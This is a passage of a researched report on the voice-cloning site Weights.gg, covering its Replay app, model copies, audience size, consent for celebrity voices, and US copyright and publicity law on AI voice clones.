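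On the main screen, the user could add a song as a file, a new recording or a YouTube link. Below that was a list of voices, many of them singers or characters from cartoons and anime. Most weren't on the computer yet, and clicking an icon beside a voice downloaded its model. The user then pressed "Create Song", and Replay did the separation, conversion and mixing itself. A setting called "Stem Only" stopped after the separation, which was useful for karaoke.

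Rocky's version had no button for saving the finished song, even though the program had made it on the user's own computer. It offered sharing links instead. These links need a copy of the song on a server, so shared covers didn't stay only on the user's computer.

A later version on MuseHub could blend several voices or switch between them during a song, and could convert speech and typed text. It could also train a new voice model on the user's graphics card, so someone with a good enough computer could go from raw recordings to a finished cover without using the company's computers.

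One reviewer on MuseHub called Replay the best program they had used since copyright problems closed other voice apps, but complained that the store's version was out of date. Another tried several times to install it but never got past downloading the AI components.

### Who had copies of the models

The public library was on the website, and people could train a voice or make a cover there without installing Replay, the desktop program. News reports of the OpenAI deal tend to blur the two together. Biometric Update describes Replay as the app people used to create and share voice models, and Techstrong's *OpenAI quietly acquires voice cloning startup Weights.gg amid rising synthetic media controversies* calls the site a social platform "centered around" Replay. The Decoder is more accurate in describing the site itself as the place where people made and shared models, though it doesn't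 mention Replay.

When someone made a cover on the website, the voice model could stay on the company's servers, and the company could withdraw it at any time. Using the same voice in Replay put the file on the user's hard drive. If the company later removed the voice from its library, nobody new could get it there, but people who already had the file could keep using it in Replay or any other program that runs RVC models.

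Visitors with an account could also download models directly from the website. The Hugging Face user Roscall posted five archives with "Weights.gg Model" in their names in *voicetest*, including two models of the Korean singer Yubin's voice from different stages of her career. Each such upload made another public copy that Weights couldn't delete.

Other developers made copying even easier. One free RVC program, whose code is on Hugging Face, let users paste the address of a Weights.gg page. The program opened the Spanish version of the page, looked for a black button with rounded corners and followed its link to the model. Its author knew that a small redesign would break this, and left a comment in the code that read "Pls weights creator dont fix this because yes." The program didn't log in, so the site's rule requiring an account to download was apparently easy to get around.

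The company also kept its own copies of models rather than only linking to files elsewhere. The Neeson record includes details that the site could only have read from the model file itself. On Hugging Face, a modeler who had accidentally deleted an entire collection reassured fans that they could still download the old models from Weights.gg.

Because of these copies, closing the site couldn't erase the whole library. The models most at risk were those that people had trained on the site and used only in a browser. Replay users still had the voices they had downloaded and could probably go on using them, since the program did its conversions locally.

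### Rankings, referrals and the Discord server

The company wanted people to publish models as well as use them. According to AI Search's directory entry, the site ranked users by their contributions and popularity and displayed the top users. Most modelers were unpaid, so recognition was much of what the site could offer them. The ranking also gave them a reason to choose voices that many people would search for, such as famous singers' voices.

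Free users got one training run a week and could unlock unlimited free training by referring friends. Paying subscribers got unlimited training without referrals. The referral program was a cheap way to advertise to people who might contribute more models, but each successful referral also gave the company another user whose training it had to pay for.

AI Search also mentions a "Weights bot" that people could add to other services. It was probably a Discord bot, like the one that ran voice models for AI Hub members in 2023.

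Weights had a popular website and its own Discord server, but hobbyists mostly talked to each other elsewhere. In June 2026, two months after the site closed, Discord's *Discover Your Next Favorite Server* still listed the Weights server, with 39,174 members, 3,090 of them online. The same page listed a server named AI HUB with 530,195 members, more than 13 times as many.

### Images, video and chat characters

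In October 2023, the main attraction of Weights.gg was its collection of voices. A year later, in a hiring notice, Weights (2024) called the product "the AI inspiration platform" and invited people to create "almost anything with AI". By then the company was also using the address weights.com, where it kept the phone app's privacy policy.

By the end of 2025, the site could generate images and videos, and users could train image models on their own pictures, according to PromptLoop. It also had chat characters that remembered earlier conversations and had changing moods, according to the directory Moge. Moge suggests using them for companionship or video game dialogue, but there is no evidence of how many people did so.

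The Discord server's description invites people to "make images, videos, music, and more" and doesn't mention voices. But the phone app was still called "Weights: AI Voice Covers", and AudioCleaner AI calls covers the site's most popular tool. AudioCleaner AI was promoting its own cover generator at the time, but the app's name suggests that Weights also expected covers to attract users.

### How large it was

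The available figures measure different things, and Discord is the only source that could count directly and had no reason to exaggerate.

| What it measures | Figure | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| People using the service | "millions" | October 2024 | Weights |
| Visits in the busiest month | over 2.2 million | month not given | AudioCleaner AI |
| Voice models in the library | over 35,000 | undated | AI Search |
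| Members of the Discord server | 39,174 | June 2026 | Discord |
| Downloads of the phone app | over 275,000 | undated | Spark by MWM |
| Downloads of the phone app | about 38,000 to 76,000 | late 2025 | AppGoblin |

The company never explained whether its "millions" of users meant people in a month or everyone who had ever tried the site. The all-time count is more plausible. If the average visitor came five times a month, 2.2 million monthly visits would be 440,000 people. As new people arrived and others lost interest, the total could reach the millions over a couple of years.

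The visit count is uncertain because AudioCleaner AI doesn't explain where it got the number. It names the United States, Russia and South Korea as strong markets, but Moge puts China first with 13% of traffic, followed by Russia with 11% and the United States with 5%. The two may describe different months. If Moge's figures are roughly right, most of the audience was outside the United States.

AI Search's entry often uses phrases like "appears to" and "likely", so it is probably based on the site's public pages, without much testing. The figure of 35,000 models may well have come from the site itself. That number is plausible for a library that began with a bulk import and then offered free training, but there were fewer than 35,000 different voices, since a popular singer could have many models by different people or from different periods.

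The two estimates of the app's downloads differ by a factor of at least three, and neither seems to be an actual count. AppGoblin's range is exactly 50 to 100 times the app's 757 ratings, so it looks like a rule-of-thumb estimate based on ratings. Spark by MWM's download figure is about 300 times the 900 ratings it lists.

**Storage.** The company didn't publish the size of its library in bytes, but the archives that users saved allow a rough estimate. Roscall's five range from 53.2 to 121 MB. Two more, from noelsalazar, in *ai_voice / isla*, and noelsalazar, in *ai_voice / sam*, are 90.1 and 80.7 MB. The average of the seven is about 75 MB, which gives

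35,000 models × 75 MB = 2,625,000 MB, or about 2.6 terabytes.

If every model were as large as the biggest archive, the total would be about 4.2 terabytes. This estimate is based on only seven files from two people, and it leaves out the images, videos and finished songs. Even the higher figure would fit on a single consumer hard drive, so storing the voices was a minor expense next to training and running them. An outsider could also have copied the entire library, given enough time.

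## Whose voices were shared, and with whose consent

Most of the evidence about which celebrities were in the library comes from other outlets' summaries of the New York Times article on the OpenAI deal. The Decoder mentions Samuel L. Jackson, Taylor Swift and Donald Trump. Biometric Update adds Joe Biden and two cartoon characters. The table below lists the names from these summaries and the two actors whose model pages survive on Hugging Face.

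| Kind of voice | Examples from the library | Who else has an interest |
|---|---|---|
| Musicians | Taylor Swift, Kanye West, members of Blackpink | Record labels, songwriters |
| Actors | Samuel L. Jackson, Liam Neeson, Arnold Schwarzenegger | Film studios, companies that pay to use the voice |
| Politicians | Donald Trump, Joe Biden | Voters |
| Cartoon characters | Bugs Bunny, Daffy Duck | Studios, and every actor who has played the character |

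Journalists choose names that readers will recognize, so the list is weak evidence of which voices people used most. None of the summaries mentions anyone on the list giving permission.

### More than one person's voice

An AI cover usually involves two singers. The cover of "Cuff It" in Rihanna's voice has her timbre, but its timing and melody come from Beyoncé's recording. In a 2023 submission to US trade officials, quoted by TorrentFreak, the RIAA complained that cloning services infringe the rights of both the cloned artists and "those that own the sound recordings in each underlying musical track".

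Trump and Biden don't sell their voices, but a convincing imitation of either can hurt other people. In January 2024, some New Hampshire voters got a phone call that imitated Biden's voice and urged them not to vote in the state's primary. Nothing links the call to Weights.gg, but anyone with a decent model of Biden's voice could have made the recording.

Cartoon characters are the most complicated case. Warner Bros. owns Bugs Bunny and Daffy Duck, but Mel Blanc performed both voices for decades until his death in 1989, and several actors have played them since. A model labeled "Bugs Bunny" could imitate any of these actors or a mixture of them. The Link model from the previous section is even more complicated, since Nintendo owns the character, other companies made the CD-i games, and an actor read the lines.

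The studio and the performer can also want different things. A studio might welcome a voice clone to avoid absences through illness and requests for higher pay. For Darth Vader, the two apparently agreed. Fortune (2024) reports that James Earl Jones approved the use of old recordings to continue the character's voice, according to a sound editor at Skywalker Sound, and guided the performance for a Disney+ series. Jones didn't create the voice entirely on his own. He had wanted to make Vader more human, but George Lucas told him to keep to a narrow range of expression because the character's body was partly mechanical.

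Even a deal like this affects people outside it. The voice actor Brock Powell warned that using a voice like Jones's forever could eliminate the need for some other actors.

### What Samuel L. Jackson has said

According to PYMNTS's summary of the Times's reporting, Swift and Jackson have both opposed the use of AI to clone their voices. The summary doesn't quote either of them.

Jackson's closest first-hand statement is in *Samuel L. Jackson on 'Secret Invasion', the writers strike and threats*, a 2023 interview by Stern. Stern asked about the fear that studios would use AI to put actors in films after their deaths. Jackson said he had wondered about this since George Lucas had him scanned for *The Phantom Menace*, and that Marvel scanned him every time his costume changed. When a contract contains the words "in perpetuity" and "known and unknown", he said, "I cross that shit out", and he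 advised future actors to do the same.

Jackson was talking about body scans and film studios, but his objection also applies well to a downloadable voice model. The file doesn't expire, and whoever has it can use it for anything, including things nobody had thought of when the modeler made it.

Jackson doesn't object to every artificial version of himself. *Hold on to Your Butts* (Newcomb, 2019) reported that his voice was coming to Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant. Amazon later let customers say "Hey Samuel" to get jokes and weather forecasts in his voice, at an introductory price of 99 cents, and added more swearing because customers wanted it. So PYMNTS's summary is probably too broad. Jackson seems to oppose copies whose terms he hasn't agreed to, and an anonymous fan who makes a model of his voice doesn't offer him any terms.

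### Which singers hobbyists cloned most

*DeepDrake ft. BTS-GAN and TayloRVC*, by Feffer, Lipton and Donahue, gives a more systematic count for two other voice libraries, the AI Hub Discord server and Uberduck (a company's website that required less technical skill). The paper does not cover Weights.gg, whose earliest known pages date from about three months after its data collection.

On May 31, 2023, the researchers recorded the title, date and tags of every post in AI Hub's channel for voice models. They also downloaded Uberduck's descriptions of all its available models. They identified the artists by hand, then looked up each one's genre, region and popularity in the music databases MusicBrainz and Spotify.

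Researchers found voice models of nearly 400 artists on AI Hub and over 50 on Uberduck. They don't give a total number of models, but AI Hub members posted more than 100 a week in the first four weeks of May, so there must have been at least 400 models. About a month earlier, Vice had reported just over 70.

Some artists had several models because hobbyists used different software or wanted the voice from a different part of a career. Britney Spears, for instance, had early and recent versions. These were the ten artists with the most models in each library:

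| Models per artist | On AI Hub | On Uberduck |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Michael Jackson | none |
| 7 | Juice WRLD | none |
| 6 | Playboi Carti | none |
| 5 | Eminem, Notti Osama | Eminem |
| 4 | Kanye West, Ariana Grande, Jungkook, Britney Spears, Irene | none |
| 3 | below the top ten | Juice WRLD, Playboi Carti |
| 2 | below the top ten | Lady Gaga, Freddie Mercury, XXXTentacion, E-40, Lil Uzi Vert, B La B |
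| 1 | below the top ten | 21 Savage |

Three of the top five voices on AI Hub belonged to musicians who had died. Michael Jackson and Juice WRLD left large catalogs and many fans who wanted more. Notti Osama was a New York rapper who died in 2022 at the age of 14. Modelers could not have asked any of them for permission, though their families might have had views on the use of their voices.

Taylor Swift, whom nearly every account of Weights.gg mentions, had at most four models on AI Hub, since she isn't in the top ten. Rap and hip-hop were the most common genres in both libraries, and very popular Black American men were the largest group. Feffer and colleagues warn that using these voices could be a digital form of blackface when the user isn't Black, and they raise a similar concern about East Asian singers. They had no data on who the modelers were, so they couldn't tell how often this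 happened.

The artists cloned on AI Hub fell into two clusters by popularity, so users weren't only cloning superstars. Less famous singers have less legal help and might never learn that a model of their voice exists.

The researchers call their work preliminary. They counted models rather than songs, and a single Drake model could have produced more covers than all ten Michael Jackson models. They didn't analyze the hundreds of messages posted each day in the channels where members shared their songs. The study also includes only musicians and was done when AI Hub was about two months old.

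If Weights.gg filled its library by importing models from AI Hub, as its page codes suggest, its first singers were probably a similar mix. The study can't show what users added over the next two and a half years.

### What Weights.gg asked of uploaders

The Decoder, Biometric Update and PYMNTS describe the cloning but not what the site required of uploaders or how it handled complaints, so their coverage doesn't confirm a claim, credited to the Times, that the site required no consent.

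Weights.gg published the Liam Neeson model with a description that openly mentioned movie scenes as training audio. The site also let people train a voice from a YouTube video, which made it easy to copy someone else's voice. Most people who wanted to copy their own voice wouldn't have needed this feature. If the company imported its first models automatically, nobody can have checked each one for permission.

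Even if the company's terms required consent, that alone would be little evidence that users obtained it. Uberduck's terms required users to have all the necessary rights to the voices they created, but the site still had five models of Eminem's voice.

### How other libraries handled consent

The policy that takes the least work is to publish everything and remove a voice when somebody objects. Jammable, a cover site formerly named Voicify, had about 3,000 voice models when the BPI, the British record labels' trade group, threatened to sue it in February 2024, according to Music Business Worldwide. The OECD's *UK Music Industry Threatens Legal Action Against AI Voice Cloning Platform Jammable* (2024) notes that some models came down after the industry complained. Weights.gg probably worked in much the same way.

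This policy lets a library grow quickly, but the people in it have to find their own clones, often after others have downloaded them.

In an undated notice, Uberduck said it would remove all public voices contributed by users. It kept the voices of actors who had made agreements with the company. Users could still use the voices they had created and control who else could access them.

This ended the public library but not the cloning. Someone who had made an Eminem model could presumably keep using it privately. In the same notice, Uberduck said it would add zero-shot voice creation, so private cloning was about to get easier.

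Fish Audio, a California start-up, has a library of two million user-submitted voices, more than 50 times the number of models that a directory reported for Weights.gg. In *Fish Audio raises $52m to give voice AI away & charge enterprises*, Dina (2026) calls this library both the source of the company's value and its biggest liability. Fish Audio says more than 8 million people use its models, the newest of which can clone a voice from five seconds of audio.

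Under the rules in Fish Audio (2026), performers who want a voice removed need an account, a government photo ID and evidence connecting them to the voice, such as film credits, contracts or a press release. A manager also needs a signed letter from the performer. A complaint that a model "sounds like me" isn't enough, because the company says its reviewers can't make legal decisions by listening.

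Requiring proof makes it harder for a prankster or a rival to have an actor's licensed voice taken down. But the rules suit professionals best. A schoolteacher whose students have cloned her voice has no film credits, and Juice WRLD is dead, so he can't sign a letter. In July 2026 Fish Audio added a faster process that includes voice verification, which may help the teacher but not the rapper's family.

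One modeler on Hugging Face switched to publishing only voices whose owners had agreed, and included evidence of consent in each model's archive. This was usually a screenshot of a private message or, for video game and text-to-speech voices, of the terms of service. The modeler refused to share older models, joking about a visit from the government, but told people who already had them that they could pass them on at their own risk.

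Screenshots are easy to fake, and a game company's terms don't show that the actor agreed. But this hobbyist, who worked alone and for free, documented consent more carefully than many companies did.

A company can set a stricter rule by letting people share only their own voices. Under ElevenLabs' sharing terms, users must make the model from their own voice and can't share an altered version of it. Kyutai, a French AI laboratory, collects short recordings from volunteers, who must check consent boxes before donating. Neither approach would provide the voice of a cartoon character such as Daffy Duck.

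Some celebrities also allow their voices to be cloned, but usually for money. Romano Law's *AI Voice Cloning in Hollywood* (2026) describes agreements that let ElevenLabs replicate the voices of Matthew McConaughey and Michael Caine. A company with six employees could not realistically negotiate such a deal for each of 35,000 models. A library that requires permission will therefore be much smaller and will lack most of the voices that made Weights.gg popular.

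### The argument over fan clones

The hobbyists' best argument is that people have always done impressions. Nobody needs Jackson's permission to imitate him at a party, and a voice model lets people who are bad at impressions do the same. Much of what hobbyists make also has no official equivalent. No studio was about to release new dialogue for the CD-i version of Link, so a fan who makes some isn't taking a job from anyone.

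The tools were also free or nearly free for people who could never have hired an actor. Professionals find voice conversion useful for the same reason. A sound editor interviewed in /Film's *A.I. Has Hollywood Voice Actors Trapped Between Peril And Possibility* used to gather friends in a recording booth to perform stray lines. Now the editor performs all the lines alone and uses software to change the voices.

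Parody is a good defense of many covers, but a weaker defense of publishing the voice models used to make them. A recording of Trump singing a love song is obviously parody, but the same model can also be used to fake an announcement, and the person who published it has no control over how strangers use it.

"Weird Al" Yankovic, whose voice appeared in a random sample of the AI Hub models, has made a career of parody songs while still asking the original artists for permission first.

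PYMNTS cites research in which listeners could no longer tell cloned voices from real ones. Even a clone that does no financial damage can make someone seem to express opinions they don't have. Lake (2026) reports in *Morgan Freeman says AI should do ‘what we actually are dreaming of’* that Freeman has had this problem. A hobbyist can reduce the risk by labeling a cover as AI, but labels tend to disappear when other people repost the audio.

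Freeman also objects to losing work. "If you're gonna do it without me, you're robbing me," he said, according to eWeek's *Morgan Freeman on AI Mimicking His Voice* (2025). His argument is strongest when someone would otherwise have paid him, for instance to narrate. Alexa users had to pay for Jackson's voice, and a free copy competes with the paid one.

The argument about lost income is much weaker for a home-recorded cover that nobody would have paid a star to sing. There is little evidence of how much money fan clones cost anyone, and the total probably depends on a few commercial uses. Working voice actors may have the most to lose, because they get hired for the kind of small jobs that a sound editor can now do alone.

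Nancy Cartwright, who has played Bart Simpson for more than 35 years, is less worried. She told /Film that technology alone can never replicate the nuances of a human performance. Her argument applies better to text-to-speech than to voice conversion, which keeps a human performance but lets someone other than Cartwright give it.

Some performers would object to having no say in the cloning of their voices, even if they lost nothing by it. In August 2026, more than 80 performers, including Nicola Coughlan and Hugh Bonneville, backed a British campaign for legal protection of the voice, according to The News International's *Hollywood stars back UK campaign against AI voice cloning* (2026). The organizers say three seconds of audio is now enough to make a convincing clone.

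Another British letter, organized by the performers' union Equity, followed on November 30. Inquisitr's *Ian McKellen and Kate Winslet sign letter seeking AI replica rights* (2026) reports that the signatories want people to be able to object to unauthorized replicas of their appearance, voice, mannerisms and movement. Equity says more than 5,000 members signed. The Guardian reported more than two dozen signatories, presumably counting only the famous ones.

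The letter asks for the same rights for politicians and the general public, which goes well beyond protecting stars' earnings. Some political satire would be harder to make if politicians could veto it. The request is easier to defend for the general public. A hobbyist can at least argue that Trump and Swift chose public life and can afford lawyers, but can't say the same of a classmate whose voice somebody copied from a video.

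## What the law allowed singers, actors and record labels to do

No single US law covered voice cloning while Weights.gg was open. Copyright protected recordings and songs, and some state laws protected a person's voice, so who had legal grounds to object depended on what a user had done.

Suppose a fan named Beth trains a model of Taylor Swift's voice on Swift's albums and publishes it on Weights.gg. Carlos finds it there, uses it to put Swift's voice on Dolly Parton's recording of "Jolene", and posts the cover online. Neither asks anyone's permission.

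| Act | Who could object | Under what law | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beth copies Swift's albums for training | Owner of Swift's recordings, songwriters | Copyright | Whether the copying is fair use |
| Beth and Weights.gg publish the model | Owner of Swift's recordings | Copyright | Whether a model is a copy |
| Beth and Weights.gg publish the model | Swift | State laws on the use of a voice | Whether the site is immune |
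| Carlos converts "Jolene" | Owner of Parton's recording | Copyright | Whether the new vocal contains the old one |
| Carlos posts the cover | Owner of Parton's recording, Parton as songwriter | Copyright | Little, if he keeps the original backing |
| Carlos posts the cover | Swift | State laws on the use of a voice | Whether a free cover is commercial, and free speech |

Record labels own most singers' recordings, so the label usually has the copyright claims and the singer has the claims about the voice. Taylor Swift could make both kinds of claim, because she has owned the recordings of all her albums since May 2025, when she bought back the first six. Actors are usually in a weaker position than Swift. If a hobbyist trains a model of Liam Neeson on movie scenes, the studios can object to the copying, but Neeson generally can't.

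### Copying recordings to train a model

Beth has to copy Swift's songs to train a model. She needs them as audio files, and RVC then cuts them up and saves the pieces. Only a recording's owner has the right to reproduce it, so Beth has infringed copyright unless an exception applies.

Her best hope is fair use. A judge would weigh the purpose of the copying, the kind of work, the amount she copied and the effect on the market for the original. Beth charges nothing, and nobody will download her model instead of buying *1989*, because it can't play the album. But she copied whole songs to imitate the singer on them, and the imitation might compete with Swift for new work. Judges have disagreed about whether training AI is fair use, and their rulings are an uncertain guide to one fan's model because they have mostly concerned commercial systems trained on huge collections.

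Taking the songs from YouTube could be a separate violation. The RIAA, the US record labels' trade group, argues that ripping audio from YouTube breaks the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), TorrentFreak reports. Weights.gg let people train a voice from a YouTube link, so its own software presumably did the ripping.

An owner who registered a recording in time can claim from $750 to $30,000 per work without proving any loss, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was willful. For a model trained on ten separately released singles, the total could range from $7,500 (10 × $750) to $1.5 million (10 × $150,000). The hard part is proving what someone copied on a home computer, though some members of AI Hub made this easy by posting their training sets.

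### Why copyright doesn't protect the sound of a voice

Copyright protects works fixed in a lasting form, such as a recording. It doesn't protect Swift's voice itself, because a voice is closer to an ability and includes every sound she could make but hasn't.

Section 114(b) of the Copyright Act, printed in OpenJurist's *17 USC 114*, also limits what the owner of a recording can control. The owner's rights cover copies that recapture "the actual sounds fixed in the recording", but not a separate recording made up entirely of new sounds, however closely those resemble the original.

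This rule dates from the 1970s and protects human imitators. A tribute band can imitate Taylor Swift's recording of "Shake It Off" exactly, and if it performs everything itself and pays the songwriters, the recording's owner has no claim. The section has no exception for imitations made by computer.

Biometric Update therefore overstates the law when it calls the Bugs Bunny and Daffy Duck clones on Weights.gg copies of "copyrighted voices". Warner Bros. has copyright in the cartoons and can claim it in the characters. It might argue that a recognizable voice is part of a character, but that is different from claiming to own the sound of the voice.

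### Whether a voice model is an infringing copy

If Beth's model counted as a copy of Swift's recordings, every download would be another infringement, and the owner of the recordings could demand the model's removal as if it were a pirated song. Whether such a model is a copy matters more for a library like Weights.gg than for Beth, since the library's main business was distributing these files.

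The model's weights let a computer produce Swift's timbre, but somebody has to supply the words and tune before it can generate "Shake It Off." The index file, which RVC uses to look up similar sounds, comes closer to being a copy of the recordings because it stores measurements of the training audio itself. But each measurement describes only a fiftieth of a second, and most of the melody is missing.

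The owner would reply that an MP3 is also just a list of numbers until a program decodes it, and that section 114(b) covers copies that recapture sounds "directly or indirectly". The owner could also rely on the right to control derivative works, which the federal code defines to include any form in which someone has "recast, transformed, or adapted" a work (GPO, 2008). For sound recordings, however, section 114(b) limits that right to works that rearrange, remix or otherwise alter the actual sounds.

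In a May 2025 report, the US Copyright Office said that whether a model's weights are an infringing copy depends on how much protected material the model has memorized. That November, the English High Court ruled that the weights of Stability AI's image generator were not an infringing copy of Getty Images' photographs, because they didn't store the photographs. A week later, a Munich court ruled that OpenAI's models did contain copies of German song lyrics, which ChatGPT could reproduce from simple prompts.

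The laws and facts differed, but both courts considered what the model retained from its training data. On that point, an ordinary RVC model seems closer to Stability's model than to OpenAI's, though a badly overtrained one might retain more. Neither decision binds US courts.

### Converting a song and releasing the result

AI covers usually keep the original backing track, so Carlos's version of "Jolene" contains the guitars from Parton's recording. The owner of that recording has a straightforward copyright claim. Section 114(b) doesn't help Carlos, because it allows only imitations that consist "entirely" of newly recorded sounds.

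The vocal is harder to judge. RVC measures Parton's performance, discards the audio and generates new sound from an artificial buzz, so Carlos could argue that the result contains none of her recorded sounds. But the exception also requires the recording to be "independent", and a label could reasonably argue that a vocal isn't independent if software made it by following every slide and pause in an existing one. The RIAA treats converted songs as unauthorized derivative works.

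If Carlos sings "Jolene" himself, over his own guitar, and then converts his voice to Swift's, the owner of Parton's recording has no claim.

Parton also wrote the song, which has its own copyright. In the United States, anyone can release an audio cover of a published song by following a licensing procedure and paying a set royalty. This license doesn't cover copying somebody else's recording without permission, so Carlos could use it for his homemade version but not for the usual AI cover. He would need separate permission to put the song in a video.

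Swift can't use her copyrights against the cover because it contains nothing from her albums, so she needs a law that protects her voice.

### The right of publicity

In many US states, the right of publicity lets people control commercial use of their name, likeness or voice. The most important case applying it to imitated voices began in 1985, when Ford's advertising agency wanted Bette Midler to sing in a car commercial and her manager said no. The agency, which had a license for the song, "Do You Want to Dance", hired one of Midler's former backup singers and told her to sound as much like Midler's record as she could. People who knew Midler thought the voice in the commercial was hers.

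Midler sued. California's statute on using a person's voice covered only the actual voice, not an imitation. But in 1988 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held that the state's judge-made law separately barred advertisers from deliberately imitating the distinctive voice of a widely known professional singer to sell a product. A jury awarded Midler $400,000.

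Tom Waits won much more. Waits refused on principle to make commercials, so for a 1988 Doritos radio ad, Frito-Lay's agency used a musician who did a very good impression of him. The ad's song resembled "Step Right Up", in which Waits makes fun of salesmen. In 1992 the Ninth Circuit upheld $375,000 in compensation and $2 million in punitive damages. More than half of the compensation was for injury to his feelings, so a singer can recover compensation even for work they would never have taken.

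Both companies used the voice to sell something else. Carlos's free cover doesn't do that, so it is a poor target for this kind of claim. Weights.gg is a better target because it sold subscriptions, and celebrity voices were part of the attraction.

A video game case is closer to what the site offered. In *Band Hero*, players could make a realistic Gwen Stefani perform other artists' songs, although her band, No Doubt, had agreed to appear only with its own songs. The publisher, Activision, argued that free speech protected the game. In 2011 a California appeals court disagreed, mainly because the game showed the musicians doing exactly what had made them famous. Swift could make the same argument against a model that makes her sing "Jolene", but a model that makes Trump sing it is easier to defend because he isn't famous for singing.

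Californian judges are now considering similar claims about AI. David Greene, a former host on the American radio network NPR, sued Google over an AI voice in NotebookLM, a research assistant that can turn a user's documents into a podcast. *Google Must Answer Former NPR Host's AI Voice Claims In Court* (Coats, 2026) reports that in October 2026 a judge rejected Google's attempt to end the case at the start, though Greene still has to prove his claims.

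### Tennessee's ELVIS Act

Tennessee passed the first state law written with AI voice clones in mind. The *Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security Act of 2024*, usually called the ELVIS Act, took effect on July 1, 2024, and was in force for the last 21 months that Weights.gg was online. It defines a voice as a sound that people can readily identify with a particular person, whether it is the real voice or a simulation. California's statute, by contrast, covers only the real voice, as the court held in *Midler*.

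The older Tennessee law mostly concerned advertising, merchandise and fundraising. According to the Right of Publicity Roadmap, a guide to state laws, the new act also creates liability for noncommercial uses, with the First Amendment as the only apparent limit. Anyone who makes a person's voice available to the public, knowing that the person hasn't authorized it, can be sued. Carlos could therefore face a lawsuit in Tennessee over his cover even if he earns nothing from it.

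The act also covers people who distribute "an algorithm, software, tool, or other technology" whose main purpose or function is to produce the voice of "a particular, identifiable individual", if they know that the individual hasn't authorized this. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2024) describes the provision as aimed squarely at those responsible for any AI model or platform that lets users create AI-generated audio tracks. But the wording the firm quotes lacks the phrase "particular, identifiable" and the knowledge requirement, both of which are in the act as passed.

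Because of that phrase, the act fits each celebrity model in the library much better than it fits the software that ran them. Beth's model only imitates one person, while RVC and Replay can produce almost any voice, including the user's own, so imitating one person is not their main purpose.

A company with 35,000 models could still argue that it didn't know which ones lacked permission. That would be hard to believe about a model of Taylor Swift, and impossible to believe after her lawyers had written to the company about it.

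The act also lets a label with an exclusive recording contract sue on its artist's behalf, so the label can object to an imitation that copyright allows. Several of the singers whom hobbyists cloned most on AI Hub were dead. Under the act, heirs keep the right for at least ten years after a death and lose it only if they then make no commercial use of the person's identity for two years. Selling old recordings counts as use, so an estate can keep the right indefinitely by keeping an album on sale.

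The act exempts news, criticism, satire, parody and some other uses, to the extent that the First Amendment protects them. A sincere fan cover doesn't clearly fit any of these exemptions. A Tennessee court would also need jurisdiction over Weights, a San Francisco company, before it could rule, and Weights could have disputed that jurisdiction.

### *Lehrman v. Lovo*

A case about two actors who weren't famous, Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage, is the best guide to how a US court would treat a commercial voice library. They sold voice recordings in 2019 and 2020 through Fiverr, a website for hiring freelancers. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Lehrman v. Lovo Inc* (2025), the buyers turned out to be employees of Lovo, a company that sells AI voice-overs. The actors say the buyers had promised to limit how the recordings would be used. Lovo then offered clones of their voices to its customers under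 other names.

The two brought 16 claims, according to Skadden's *New York Court Tackles the Legality of AI Voice Cloning* (2025). On July 10, 2025, Judge J. Paul Oetken of the federal court in Manhattan decided which could continue. He assumed the actors' account was true and considered only whether the claims were legally sound.

The judge dismissed most of the federal claims, including the trademark claims. The copyright claims over the clones' speech failed because section 114(b) allows imitations. Sage could continue with her claim that Lovo had played her actual recordings in presentations. The same rule applies to Carlos's two versions of "Jolene", since copyright covers the sounds someone recorded, not sounds that merely resemble them.

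The state-law claims did better, and Tushnet (2025), in *AI voice cloning opinion narrows claims to ROP*, lists publicity, consumer protection and breach of contract among those that survived. The judge was willing to apply New York's publicity law, which was over a century old, to a digital clone. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Fundamental Copyright Principles Underscored in AI Context* (2025), likewise concludes that state laws matter more than federal ones for actors in this position.

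Contract law would rarely have helped the people in the Weights.gg library. Lehrman and Sage had messages that restricted what the buyer could do, but Swift has never agreed to anything with Beth, so Beth has no contract to break. The publicity ruling is more useful to Swift because it doesn't depend on any dealings between the performer and the company.

### The NO FAKES Act

The NO FAKES Act would create a national right over a person's voice and visual likeness, so performers wouldn't have to find a state whose law helps them. According to S&P Global (2026), people and companies would be liable for distributing unauthorized AI replicas, and platforms would be liable for hosting them if they knew the person hadn't consented. Some uses would be exempt, including certain uses that the First Amendment protects.

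In 2024 and 2025, senators introduced versions of a bill to protect individuals and creators from deepfakes, but none became law. On June 18, 2026, the Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved a new version (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes*, 2026). Hollywood, the record industry and several large technology companies supported it.

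On September 30, Senator Ted Cruz blocked the bill on the Senate floor, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026), which cites Politico. Cruz and Blackburn, the bill's Republican sponsor, have long disagreed about how to regulate AI. The bill can still pass, but it needs a vote in the full Senate and then the House of Representatives. Weights.gg had been offline for six months when Cruz blocked the bill.

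### The site's defenses

So far the analysis has mostly treated Beth and the website as equally responsible, but US law gives websites two important protections for what their users post. Weights.gg could have tried to use both.

Under the DMCA's copyright safe harbor, a site doesn't owe damages for infringing files that it stores at a user's direction if it meets certain conditions. It must register an agent to receive complaints, remove infringing files promptly when it learns of them, and ban repeat offenders. It also can't profit directly from infringement it can control. A copyright owner normally demands removal by sending a formal takedown notice that identifies the work and the infringing file.

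Takedown notices work better against pirated songs than against voice models, because a notice has to identify a copyrighted work and Swift's voice isn't one. The owner of her albums could object to training clips posted on a model's page, but to have the model itself removed, the owner would have to argue that it is a copy. Many sites would remove the model anyway, since deleting one file costs less than asking a lawyer.

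The safe harbor also covers storage only at a user's direction. If the company filled its early library by copying models from elsewhere, as its page codes suggest, no user directed it to store those files. The same problem arises with covers the site made on its own computers, because the company's software did the copying and mixing, even though a user chose the song and the voice.

Section 230, a 1996 law, prevents courts from treating a website as the publisher of what someone else provides. It has an exception for "any law pertaining to intellectual property", and federal appeals courts disagree about whether that includes state publicity laws.

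In 2007 the Ninth Circuit decided that Section 230's exception for intellectual property covers only federal intellectual property law. Perfect 10, an adult magazine publisher, had sued companies that provided services to websites with stolen photographs. The judges worried that a website would otherwise have to follow 50 different sets of state rules. Under this reading, Section 230 would protect Weights.gg from Swift's claim about a model that Beth made and uploaded.

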